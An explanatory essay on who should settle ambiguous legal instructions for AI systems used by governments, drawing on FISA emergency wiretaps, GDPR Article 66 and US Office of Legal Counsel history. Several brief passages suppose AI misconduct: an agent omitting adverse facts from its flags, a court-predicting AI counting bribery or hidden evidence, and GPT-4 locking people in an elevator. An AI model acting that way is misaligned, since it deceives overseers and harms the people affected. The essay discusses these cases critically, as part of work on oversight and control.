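# Choosing who interprets the law for public AI: speed, legitimacy and expertise

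## Why a public AI needs someone to say what the law means

A public AI is an AI system that acts for a public body and takes its instructions from law and from officials. Those instructions come as statutes, orders and court rulings, and they are often ambiguous. A government that uses a public AI has to choose an interpreter, the person or body whose reading the AI must apply when an instruction is ambiguous.

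Suppose a statute lets a benefits agency suspend payments on "reasonable evidence" of overpayment without defining the phrase. The agency's AI compares claims with payroll records overnight and finds 60,000 mismatches. In 9,000 of those cases, a second source, such as a bank statement, also suggests an overpayment. If a single mismatch counts as reasonable evidence, 60,000 households lose their payments, compared with 9,000 if the phrase requires two sources. Nothing in the statute determines which reading is correct, and the AI cannot process the files without adopting one.

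### Where the doubt comes from

"Reasonable evidence" is vague, and so are many rules with more at stake. A US Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out, the directive does not define "appropriate", and the US government has called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of one weapon system. Drafters may want vague wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that it lets legislators who disagree vote for the same phrase, each reading it the way they prefer, and that it leaves room for circumstances nobody can predict.

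Clear rules can also conflict. Suppose one section of the benefits statute requires the agency to stop improper payments at once, while another forbids it to cut off a household with children before a hearing. Courts have ways to handle such conflicts. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, for instance, and under one traditional canon (a rule of thumb for reading statutes), two provisions that truly contradict each other both lose their effect. Here, that would leave the AI with no instruction. Rules written for AI systems conflict too. When Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help draft principles for a model, He and colleagues note, the proposals included one that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

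Then there are facts that the drafters never pictured. The benefits statute may date from the time of paper pay slips, and the "second source" may now be a risk score from another computer system. Is a score evidence? He and colleagues ran a small test of this sort with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They put it in charge of an imaginary elevator and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A couple wanted to ride down to the lobby during a strict lockdown against a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in. After a later prompt told it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the reasoning that more confinement risked more harm than good. The text of the rule never changed, only the reading did. (Different AI readers of one rule also disagree with each other, to a degree that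 researchers can measure.)

### One reading, applied everywhere

Human officials face the same doubts every day. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) starts from the premise that the executive branch "must inevitably interpret the Constitution", and it can hardly avoid interpreting ordinary statutes either. The common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with this problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that an agent's instructions are often, if not always, open to interpretation. The agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and must sometimes ask, though a principal who answers every question has gained little by delegating.

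In an office of 500 caseworkers, reasonable inferences will differ. Some will suspend a payment on one mismatch, and others will telephone the claimant first. This inconsistency is unfair, but a bad reading affects only the cases handled by the caseworkers who hold it, and colleagues who work differently have a reason to question it.

A single AI removes that spread. The effect is strongest if the AI is corrigible, meaning that its builders have designed it to let its overseers correct, redirect or stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a more modest target than writing all of human morality into a machine, which is much of its appeal to safety researchers. But a corrigible AI at the benefits agency applies whatever reading its overseers supply to all 60,000 files on the same night. The overseers can correct a mistaken reading just as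 quickly, which is an advantage over retraining 500 people, but the correction comes too late for claimants who needed the money for last month's rent.

Corrigibility researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide who gives the corrections. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It says that designing agents that defer to legitimate authority and still resist misuse is an unsolved problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that an AI that accepts updates can also be updated to serve private interests, so designers must take care over who may update it, through which channels, and which updates to allow. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which makes corrigibility the AI's only goal, likewise calls for careful governance to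 prevent misuse. A ruling on what "reasonable evidence" means changes the AI's behaviour just as a software update would, so the same questions apply to it.

### The case for an AI that follows the law

An AI that only obeyed its overseers would obey their unlawful orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes AI agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. It argues for this most strongly in government. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or for fear of prison, disgrace or lawsuits, but an AI by default has none of these reasons to refuse. Remedies after the fact are already weak against the state because immunity doctrines, possible pardons and the cost of litigation protect it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical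 tax authority whose AI picks the government's opponents for audit and leaves no record of a conscious decision that anyone could challenge in court. It suggests that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a specified test of law-following.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, offer several reasons for an AI to follow the law rather than a list of ethical principles. Elected legislatures make law, so it has a better claim to bind an AI than a company's moral views. It comes from a fairly small set of authoritative texts, tends to be more precise than moral advice, and has established processes for settling disputes about its meaning. That last advantage matters most here, because it exists only for an AI that some such process can reach. Without an interpreter, one of the main reasons for preferring law to ethics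 no longer applies.

The proposal has weak points, several of which came up at the workshop. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and automatic compliance could apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. Designers would have to choose between schools of interpretation, such as textualism, which keeps to the plain meaning of the words, and purposivism, which looks to the aim behind them, and then accept that machines will apply that choice on a large scale. Developers also do not yet know how to make an AI that reliably does what its principal intends, let alone what a statute requires. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats compliance with law as a lower bound on good behaviour, with other safeguards above it.

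Recent contract negotiations between the US Department of War and AI companies show that both sides can promise to obey the law and still disagree about what the AI may do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes" in return for technical safeguards, while Anthropic rejected similar wording because existing law might leave loopholes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of a government that buys commercial datasets and analyses them with AI, which current law might not count as domestic mass surveillance. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that the disclosed terms of OpenAI's agreement effectively shift interpretation of the law to the Pentagon.

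### Doing without a human interpreter

In the research agenda at the end of *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an AI might settle legal doubts without asking anyone. It might rely on its own judgment or predict what a court would hold.

Letting an AI interpret the law for itself is worth considering because AI systems have become good at legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades, according to the workshop proceedings, and models have improved since. But the main objections would apply even to a skilled AI. An AI that reasons from first principles might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. In some cases the law may be indeterminate, with no right answer to find. Outsiders would also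 need a way to tell a good-faith reading from a rationalization. Kolt and colleagues also worry about circularity, because AI systems that shape the law governing AI in effect write their own rules without legitimate authority. At the benefits agency, the AI's reading of "reasonable evidence" might be excellent, but a claimant who asked who had decided on it would not be given a name.

Prediction answers part of this, because it ties the AI to a human source of authority. The benefits AI would estimate how a court would read the phrase and act on that estimate. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a legal duty as nothing more than a prediction of what a court will do to people who ignore it.

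Many legal questions never reach a court, which O'Keefe and colleagues call perhaps the most important practical limit of the approach. They quote the legal scholar Trevor Morrison on rules that bind the executive branch but are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning a form a judge can decide. For such rules, the AI would be predicting a decision that no court will make. Most action by the US executive branch escapes judicial review, according to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*.

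Even where a court could rule, somebody has to say what an AI may take into account when predicting the ruling. An AI that only forecast outcomes might count its own power to change them by bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, even though none of these affects whether the conduct was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues think this problem may be manageable, because human judges already make similar predictions under constraints. When a US federal court has to apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, it predicts how the state's highest court would rule. This prediction, called an "Erie guess" after a 1938 Supreme Court case, is not supposed to take into account which state judges accept bribes.

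A bare prediction also lacks reasons. According to the workshop proceedings, explanation is crucial to the legal system, and published opinions, the natural material for training a predictor, often omit part of the reasoning behind them.

Of the two, prediction looks more useful, and a public AI could sensibly rely on it for questions that courts have already examined thoroughly. It helps least with new questions and with rules that nobody can litigate, and a government AI will face many of both. Sending every question to a lawyer would fail because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, it "would dramatically decrease" the AI's efficiency. In any workable arrangement, the AI interprets the law itself in clear cases and refers doubtful ones to a human interpreter.

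### Speed, legitimacy and expertise

Three criteria help to compare possible interpreters, provided that each is concrete enough to check.

Speed here means how quickly the AI gets a usable answer after it meets a doubtful instruction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that law can govern AI agents in practice only when answers to basic legal questions are available to a machine at the time it acts. That standard is too strict for the benefits agency, which could wait a week, but it may be about right for an AI that defends a government network against an intruder. An instruction to weigh all the circumstances is not a usable answer, even if it arrives within the hour, because it leaves the AI no clearer about what to do.

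Legitimacy is the interpreter's right to decide. It depends on who appointed the interpreter, who can overrule its decisions, and whether its reasons are public. Appointment can conflict with the other two, as in the United States, where an elected president's interpretations of the law bind the executive branch. Kolt and colleagues observe that public reasons make oversight possible and partly make up for the public's inability to watch expert officials in real time. Public reasons matter for AI too, because nobody will be watching in real time when an AI suspends 60,000 payments.

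Expertise means knowing both the law and the system that will apply it. Someone interpreting "reasonable evidence" should know how courts have read similar phrases. They should also know, or be able to find out, that the payroll database runs six weeks behind, so a claimant who has just lost a job will show up as a mismatch.

An interpreter seldom has all these qualities. Agency counsel, the public body's own lawyers, can answer by the afternoon and may know the database well, but they work for the office that wants the payments stopped. A court is independent and publishes its reasons, but only after somebody sues. A legislature has the best claim to say what its own statute means, though it may take a year to do so.

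Governments could try to settle what the law means for a public AI in three ways. Under an interim ruling, the AI immediately applies a reading from agency counsel, which a court or legislature later reviews and confirms, changes or cancels. Tiered escalation sends more serious or uncertain legal questions to higher authorities. Under a default to inaction, the AI does not take a legally doubtful action until an interpreter allows it. No government appears to run any of these as a complete system for AI, so most of the evidence comes from human institutions that work the same way.

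## Interim rulings by agency counsel, step by step

Agency counsel can answer quickly, but their answer carries less authority than a court's or a legislature's. An interim ruling therefore applies only for a short time, until a body with a better claim to decide has reviewed it. Most of the design concerns the procedure that leads from counsel's answer to that review. The benefits agency and its "reasonable evidence" rule can illustrate a minimal version of that procedure.

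### From question to ruling

The AI starts by flagging the question. Of the 60,000 mismatches, the 9,000 backed by a second source meet the standard under either reading, so only the other 51,000 are in doubt. A useful flag includes the disputed phrase, the rival readings, the number of households each would affect, and what happens if nobody answers this week. It also includes facts that count against acting, above all that the payroll database runs six weeks behind.

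If the AI doesn't flag a question, it picks a reading on its own and no lawyer learns that there was a question. A one-sided flag does similar damage and is harder to notice. If the AI leaves out the six-week lag, counsel may approve suspensions for thousands of people who merely lost a job last month. Counsel can't catch that omission by reading the flag more carefully. Someone has to check a random sample of files by hand, including files the AI never flagged.

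Counsel then have a fixed time to answer. Two working days might be enough for the benefits agency, while an AI that defends a government network may need an answer within minutes. The agency also needs a rule for what the AI does if counsel miss the deadline. If the AI must wait, a slow legal office can block an action without anyone having decided against it. If the AI may go ahead, the agency can get its way by ignoring the question. The right rule depends on the action. The benefits agency can try to recover an overpayment later, so its AI should probably wait, but an intruder in a network can do more harm the longer the AI waits. The agency has to set the rule for each type of action before the first question arrives.

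Counsel must put the ruling in writing. An oral "go ahead" would be enough to set the AI running, but a claimant could not contest it and a court would have nothing to examine. An entry in the agency's register of rulings might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is a payroll mismatch alone "reasonable evidence" of overpayment? |
| Ruling | Yes, if the mismatch has lasted more than eight weeks |
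| Reason | Payroll data run six weeks behind, so a newer mismatch may only reflect a lost job |
| Scope | This benefit and this database; excludes households with children |
| Signed by | Deputy general counsel, by name |
| In force | 2 March to 1 April |
| Reviewer | Legislative committee, notified 2 March |
| Outcome | Awaiting review |

Counsel here chose an answer different from both of the AI's readings, which they could do only because the AI had mentioned the lag in its flag. They also excluded households with children, because another section of the statute forbids the agency from cutting them off before a hearing. If the ruling did not state its scope, the AI might apply it to a risk score from another computer system, a kind of evidence counsel never considered. AIs in two regional offices could also follow opposite rulings for months before anyone compared them if there were no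 register.

The AI now applies the ruling and attaches the ruling's number to every resulting suspension. Without that number, a later reversal is of little use. If the reviewer rejects the eight-week rule in late March, the agency must distinguish the households that lost money because of it from those whose payments stopped for other reasons.

The reviewer should automatically receive notice when counsel sign a ruling. If counsel could choose when to send notice, they would be most likely to delay it for the rulings they felt least sure about, especially if they were under political pressure to give the agency the answer it wanted. The reviewer then confirms the ruling, changes it, or lets it lapse on its expiry date. If rulings did not lapse, they would become permanent whenever the reviewer did nothing, and an agency that liked a ruling would have no reason to ask for a review. An agency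 could also get around the expiry date by reissuing the same ruling as soon as it lapsed, so the rules have to forbid that unless the facts have changed.

### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The US government has used a procedure of this kind for wiretaps since 1978. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government normally needs an order from a judge of a special court before it starts electronic surveillance of a suspected foreign spy or terrorist inside the country. The judge hears only the government's side. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first and obtain the order afterwards (U.S. Code, *Issuance of order*, title 50, section 1805(e)).

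The attorney general must reasonably determine that an emergency leaves no time to get a court order, even with due diligence, and that the facts would justify one. The second condition requires, among other things, probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The emergency power therefore changes when the court decides, but not the legal test. Counsel at the benefits agency have a harder task when they issue an interim ruling for an AI, because they have to say what the test is, while the attorney general applies a known test to one set of facts.

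Under FISA, only the "Attorney General" can grant an emergency authorization. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) noted in a letter to Congress that this term covers the attorney general, an acting attorney general, the deputy attorney general and the assistant attorney general for national security. An FBI agent or a department lawyer can only request an emergency authorization.

The attorney general must inform a judge, personally or through a designee, at the time of the authorization. The government must then submit a full application as soon as practicable and within seven days at most. In the meantime, it must follow the minimization procedures that would apply under a judge's order, which limit what it collects, keeps and shares about Americans. If no order is issued, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it sought, when the judge refuses the application,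 or after seven days, whichever comes first.

After a refusal, the government may not use the information it has already collected, or any evidence derived from it, in a trial, hearing or other proceeding before a court, grand jury, agency or legislative committee anywhere in the country. If the information concerns a "United States person", roughly a citizen or permanent resident, federal officers may not use or disclose it in any other way without that person's consent, unless the attorney general approves the use because the information points to a threat of death or serious bodily harm. The same limits apply whenever the surveillance ends without an order, so the government can't avoid them by starting a wiretap and never applying for an order.

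When no order follows, the judge must also have notice served on any United States person named in the application, though the neighbouring section of the U.S. Code that requires this also allows the notice to be postponed or dropped. Enforcement is the weak point, because the attorney general, who heads the department that wanted the information, is responsible for checking that officials respect the bar on using it.

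Section 1805 contains a smaller version of the same arrangement for lower-ranking officials. Since 2015, if a foreigner under surveillance turns out to have entered the United States, the head of an intelligence agency may continue the monitoring for up to 72 hours when a gap would threaten someone's life or safety. The agency head must promptly notify the attorney general and request an emergency authorization. If the attorney general declines, or no court order follows, the agency may not even keep what it collected in those hours, again except where there is a threat to life. The lower-ranking official gets less time and faces a stricter penalty, which seems a sensible pattern for a legal office where junior lawyers answer the AI's questions at night.

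The seven-day limit on emergency wiretaps was 24 hours in the original 1978 act, as printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large. FISA has a matching power for physical searches, and Congress raised its limit from 24 hours to 72 in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, according to the amendment notes to section 1824 of the U.S. Code. A day may have been too short to prepare a proper application, but the government can now watch someone for seven times as long as in 1978 before a judge has ruled.

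In April 2024 Congress told the attorney general to issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications targeting United States persons would be accurate and complete. A judge who hears only one side depends on that side for the facts, just as agency counsel depend on what the AI puts in its flag.

### How often the government uses the emergency power

Official figures are patchy, and the most informative come from the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General John Ashcroft* (2003) counted more than 1,000 applications to the FISA court in 2002, including 170 emergencies, or about one in six. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*, reported that Ashcroft had authorized more than 170 emergency searches since the attacks, compared with 47 by other attorneys general in the previous 20 years. This seems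 to be the same number given for a longer period, about 18 months, but even over that period the yearly rate is nearly 50 times the earlier average.

The attacks must explain much of the rise. Congress's December 2001 extension from 24 to 72 hours may also have contributed by making the emergency route more practical. A procedure that attorneys general had used two or three times a year became routine.

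The public cannot tell how often the court has refused to approve emergency authorizations. Under the U.S. Code's *Report of electronic surveillance* and the section after it, the attorney general must tell four congressional committees twice a year how many emergency authorizations there were and how many the court later approved or denied. The annual public report combines emergency cases with ordinary ones, giving one total for orders denied and another, rounded to the nearest 500, for people targeted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FISA Reports*, an index of what the department has released, lists no separate series on emergency wiretaps. Around June 2007 the department sent Congress a report with a section on emergency authorizations. EPIC (2016), a US privacy organization, later published a copy released under freedom-of-information law, but it is redacted and shows no legible total.

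Secrecy does not fully explain this, because the department publishes a separate emergency count for pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone calls without recording the conversation. The count was zero for the first half of 2024 and zero again for the second half of 2025. A similar figure for wiretaps, with the number of refusals beside it, would show whether attorneys general predict the court well. If judges refused one emergency application in 100, the attorney general's judgement would look like a good temporary substitute for theirs, and at one in five it would not. (Even a low rate would need some care in reading, since the judges hear no opposing side.)

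### Provisional measures in European data protection

The European model deals with regulators and companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each country has a supervisory authority that enforces the rules on personal data. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland. That lead authority has to coordinate with the others, which takes time, and people elsewhere in Europe may want protection sooner.

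Article 66 lets another country's authority act alone in exceptional circumstances, if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights and freedoms. It may immediately adopt provisional measures, such as a ban on a particular use of data. The measures apply only on the authority's own territory and for a fixed period of up to three months. The authority must send them, with its reasons, to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

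If the authority thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. It must give reasons for the request, and the Board has two weeks to decide by simple majority. If three months is enough, the authority can let its measure expire without a ruling from the Board. By contrast, an attorney general who authorizes an emergency wiretap must apply to the court.

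The Board's first urgent binding decision, in 2021, went against the authority that had requested it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner was worried about an update to WhatsApp's privacy policy and terms of service. On 7 June 2021, according to JD Supra, the commissioner asked the Board to require final measures across the EU. The Board assessed the urgency itself rather than simply accepting Hamburg's view. SCL's *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision regarding Facebook Ireland case* reports that the Board found the conditions for showing an infringement and urgency were not met. It therefore did not order Ireland's authority to take final measures, but called on it to carry out a statutory investigation.

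Norway's data protection authority used the same procedure in 2023. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Its authority asked the Board to order final measures against Meta Platforms Ireland, under the paragraph of Article 66 for authorities that have already adopted a provisional measure. The EDPB's *Urgent Binding decision of the Board (Art. 66)* dates the Board's decision to 27 October 2023 and lists the legal basis for using personal data among its topics. The case is closer to an AI's legal question than an emergency wiretap is, because whether a company has a legal basis for using people's data depends on what the regulation means as well as on the facts. A national authority had acted on its own reading within its own borders, and the Board then took up the question for every country under the regulation.

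Article 66 has no equivalent of the American bar on using the results of a wiretap that is later refused. If the Board declines to order final measures, the authority's own measure expires and the decision against it is public, but the article provides no compensation for a company that had to stop a profitable activity for three months. The difference makes some sense, because FISA lets the state intrude on individuals, while Article 66 lets it restrain companies in order to protect individuals. An AI that suspends benefits also intrudes on individuals, so its interim rulings should carry the heavier consequence, as under FISA, if they are overturned.

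### One ruling, thousands of actions

Different legislatures wrote FISA and Article 66 for unrelated problems, but under both, an identifiable official or authority makes the decision and answers for it. The power expires within days or months unless somebody confirms it, and the decision-maker must notify others immediately, so they cannot keep quiet about a doubtful case. A decision-maker who makes a mistake also suffers some consequence, even if only a public defeat. All of these features could carry over to a public AI with little change.

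Both models also require urgency, and the steps at the benefits agency so far do not. Counsel there could issue an interim ruling on any doubtful phrase, even one that could easily wait for review, so they should have to explain in writing why it can't wait. This takes one sentence for network defence. It is harder for the 51,000 mismatches, and counsel might conclude that the agency should wait and collect second sources in the meantime.

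A short time limit on interim rulings also requires a reviewer who can decide before it runs out. The FISA court exists to hear such applications, and the Board has its two-week deadline, but most agencies have no comparable body. If the benefits agency's rulings lapsed after 30 days and review took a year, every ruling would lapse before it was reviewed, and the agency would soon ask for a longer limit. Before it adopts interim rulings, a government has to give a reviewer the duty and the staff to decide in time.

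Neither model involved repetition on the scale of an AI. An attorney general who wants emergency wiretaps on 170 targets has to find an emergency and a factual basis for each one. At the benefits agency, counsel sign once, and the AI can suspend 51,000 payments within hours. Neither a seven-day limit nor a one-day limit would help those households.

The register entry therefore also needs to state a maximum number of actions. The ruling would end on its expiry date or when the AI reached the maximum, whichever came first. Suppose the limit is 1,000 suspensions, the AI chooses households at random from those within the ruling's scope, and 300 of the suspended households send proof within two weeks that they had lost a job. Counsel would then know that the eight-week rule was failing before it affected any other households. Article 66 measures stop at the national border, and the agency could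 limit the damage in a similar way by applying a new reading in only one region until the review.

Because the same ruling applies to every case, the reviewer can settle the meaning of "reasonable evidence" once instead of 51,000 times. But a ruling that is right for most households can still be wrong for some, such as people with irregular wages, so the reviewer needs a sample of individual results as well as counsel's text.

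FISA's penalty carries over only in part, because it depends on the government's ability to stop information from being used. Some of what a public AI produces is information, such as a note on file that a household has probably been overpaid. If the reviewer rejects the ruling, the agency can delete the note and forbid anyone to rely on it. FISA also covers derived evidence, and the agency's rule would have to do the same, because the housing office may already have used the note to refuse an application. Suspending a payment is different, because deleting a record afterward doesn't undo the harm to a household that couldn't pay its rent. Interim rulings are therefore safest when they allow steps that the agency can undo, such as a letter asking the claimant to explain the mismatch, and they should seldom allow a suspension.

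The agency could do better than FISA on notice. Surveillance has to stay secret to work, so its targets hear nothing at the time. They may learn of an emergency wiretap later, if no order follows or if the government wants to use the results against them in a trial or other proceeding. The benefits agency doesn't have that reason for secrecy. On the day it acts, its AI can send every affected household the text of the ruling, the name of the lawyer who signed it and a way to object. An AI can easily write to thousands of people, and their replies would give the reviewer evidence that counsel did not have.

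The agency could also use the register to publish monthly figures of a kind that the public lacks for emergency wiretaps: the number of interim rulings, the number of actions taken under each, and how many rulings the reviewer had confirmed, changed or allowed to lapse. A sharp rise in rulings would suggest that the agency had begun using the interim procedure for ordinary business. A high reversal rate would be a reason to require review sooner and after fewer cases, or to stop counsel from ruling on some kinds of question.

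## How far government lawyers are independent of those they advise

Until someone reviews an interim ruling, everyone it affects depends on the judgement of lawyers whose superiors often want permission to act. In the US federal government, those superiors include the president, who can overrule any lawyer in the executive branch.

### From the president down to agency counsel

Executive Functions estimates that more than 20,000 lawyers work in the executive branch. The president has the final say on how they interpret the law, but presidents are busy and often not lawyers, so they usually delegate the task to the attorney general. By custom, the attorney general passes it on to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Each agency also has a general counsel, whose staff answer everyday questions. With minor exceptions, agency lawyers must follow the Justice Department's interpretations.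 Presidents can reverse them but have rarely done so.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) usually takes questions that are especially complex or important, or on which two agencies disagree. The Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page describes it as "in effect, outside counsel for the other agencies". OLC also reviews executive orders before the president issues them. The benefits agency's deputy general counsel would probably answer its question about "reasonable evidence", unless another agency read the phrase differently and one of them asked OLC to decide.

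Much of this is habit, and a president can rearrange the system at will. Some presidents have made the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) the main interpreter, while others have relied on a committee of lawyers led by the White House counsel, the president's in-house legal adviser. A government that assigned interim rulings to "the agency's lawyers" therefore could not be sure who would actually be making them a year later.

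### Executive Order 14215

President Trump put part of the arrangement in writing on 18 February 2025. Section 7 of Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), provides that the president and the attorney general, who acts under the president's supervision and control, "shall provide authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch". Their legal opinions are "controlling on all employees" doing official work. In regulations, guidance, court arguments and other official work, employees may not present a conflicting reading as the government's own position unless the president, or the attorney general in writing, authorizes it.

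Most of this restates the traditional view. The main change is that the order also covers independent regulatory agencies, which earlier presidents had supervised only lightly. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Executive Functions also sees a change of emphasis. Earlier presidents left almost all legal questions to lawyers outside the White House, but the words "supervision and control" suggest that this president means to take an active part.

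Under Section 8, the order does not impair any authority that the law grants to an agency or its head, and officials must carry it out consistently with applicable law. If Congress has given a named official the power to decide something, that official can still argue that the decision is theirs. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A later president could revoke the order, though the president's underlying authority would remain.

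Section 7 applies to employees, which includes the lawyers who write the AI's interim rulings but not the AI itself. A ruling on how to treat 60,000 households looks much like guidance. If the attorney general had already decided that a single payroll mismatch was enough, counsel at the benefits agency could not issue their eight-week rule without written permission.

### Pressure, secrecy and shopping for advice

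Government lawyers, like company lawyers, work for people who want to get things done, but they expect courts to check their advice less often. Executive Functions quotes Mark Paoletta, who became general counsel of the White House budget office, saying that the administration's lawyers "should be as aggressive as possible to help the president carry out his agenda". In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the services' most senior uniformed lawyers. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything". The attorney general dismissed the general counsel of the federal firearms bureau the same month. Dismissals like these would put pressure on lawyers in other agencies even if no one threatened them personally.

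Outsiders often cannot check the advice. OLC publishes some opinions within a day or two, but others come out weeks or years later. Its July 2021 opinion on the debt limit for that August appeared in April 2024, and a December 2025 opinion on a proposed military operation in Venezuela appeared three weeks after its date. Five opinions from 2020, including one about emails hacked by a foreign adversary, seem to have gone online only around the start of 2025. Nobody outside the government can tell how many opinions OLC has never released.

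An official who expects one lawyer to say no can ask another. In early 2025 the White House press secretary said that the White House counsel had approved a freeze on federal spending. Executive Functions notes that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) would normally have vetted such a directive and would probably have disliked it. An official may also avoid asking for a formal opinion, so that there is no written answer to work around.

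### The interrogation memos of 2002

On 1 August 2002 OLC sent the White House counsel a memo on the federal law against torture. The statute forbids intentionally inflicting "severe" pain but does not define "severe". OLC set the threshold for physical pain at the level that accompanies organ failure, the loss of a bodily function or death. It also argued that the statute could not constitutionally apply to interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. In a second memo that day, OLC approved particular techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

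This case had all three problems with government legal advice: the CIA wanted approval, the memos were secret, and the lawyers interpreted a vague word in a way that few outside lawyers later defended. The first memo remained in force for about 22 months, until Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over OLC in late 2003, withdrew it in June 2004, the month it leaked to the press.

Goldsmith's decision shows that OLC could correct itself under the same president, which critics of the office should take seriously. But when OLC issued a replacement memo in December 2004, it dropped the extreme definition of pain and stated in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. The treatment it had permitted therefore remained permitted. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects the reasoning of the benefits agency's counsel would have to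 say separately whether the AI must stop the suspensions.

OLC's advice also protected the people who relied on it. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within OLC's guidance. That is fair to an interrogator who was told that a technique was legal, but it means that a lawyer who wrongly approves an action can both allow it to begin and remove the threat of prosecution. An interim ruling for an AI could similarly protect the officials who ask for it.

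The process did not require anyone to re-examine the 2002 memo. It had no expiry date, and it did not go to a court or committee for a decision. With an automatic notice and a 30-day limit, someone would at least have had to defend the memo's definition of pain again in September 2002. If the only reviewer had been another lawyer in the same administration, though, the answer might well have been the same.

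### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign against the Libyan government. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw US forces from "hostilities" after 60 days if Congress has not authorized them. Congress had not authorized the campaign when the period ran out on 20 May, and American drones were still firing missiles. President Obama had to end US involvement, get approval from Congress, or conclude that the campaign did not amount to hostilities.

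That June, Charlie Savage of the New York Times reported that the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, and the acting head of OLC, Caroline Krass, believed it did. The White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, disagreed. Obama sided with Bauer and Koh, and the campaign continued. Koh later defended the position before a Senate committee, arguing that the mission was limited, that US forces had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging sustained fire with the enemy, and that there was little risk of escalation.

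Koh's reading had some basis, since the statute does not define "hostilities" and its drafters had a war like Vietnam in mind. The way the White House sought legal advice is harder to defend. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) would normally collect the agencies' views and issue an opinion that bound the agencies unless the president overruled it. In this case, according to Savage, the White House asked for views less formally, so the president could choose among several lawyers' answers without overruling a written OLC opinion.

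The Libya dispute reflects better on the government's lawyers than the interrogation memos do, but worse on the system, because Krass and Johnson gave the president independent advice that he did not want and it made no difference to the outcome. If a public AI had been running part of that campaign, its instruction would have come from whichever lawyer the president agreed with. The administration did at least explain its reading publicly within weeks, which allowed senators to question Koh in person. The 2002 memos received no such explanation while they were in use.

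### The replies

OLC accepts some of this criticism in its own guidance. Its memo on best practices, as Executive Functions quotes it, allows the office to help with "the objectives of the President" as long as the law permits it. The memo also commits the office to "advice based on its best understanding of what the law requires", rather than an advocate's defence of a policy. OLC has career lawyers who stay when presidents leave, and it generally follows its earlier opinions. Those opinions tend to favour presidential power but can also obstruct it. Two policies of the second Trump administration, on birthright citizenship and on refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated, contradict existing OLC opinions. According to Executive Functions, the White House appears to have dealt with this by giving OLC less to do. That would suggest the office does not simply approve whatever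 a president wants.

Precedent restrains the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) less than it appears to, because the office can reverse itself. In September 2022 it issued an opinion on whether the Hyde Amendment, a spending restriction, applies to transport for women seeking abortions. In July 2025, under a president of the other party, it published an opinion "reconsidering" the question. Its website lists three later opinions with "Reconsidering" in the title. Courts also reverse themselves, but rarely because an election has replaced the person in charge. If an AI followed OLC's interpretations, a reversal could change thousands of decisions at once.

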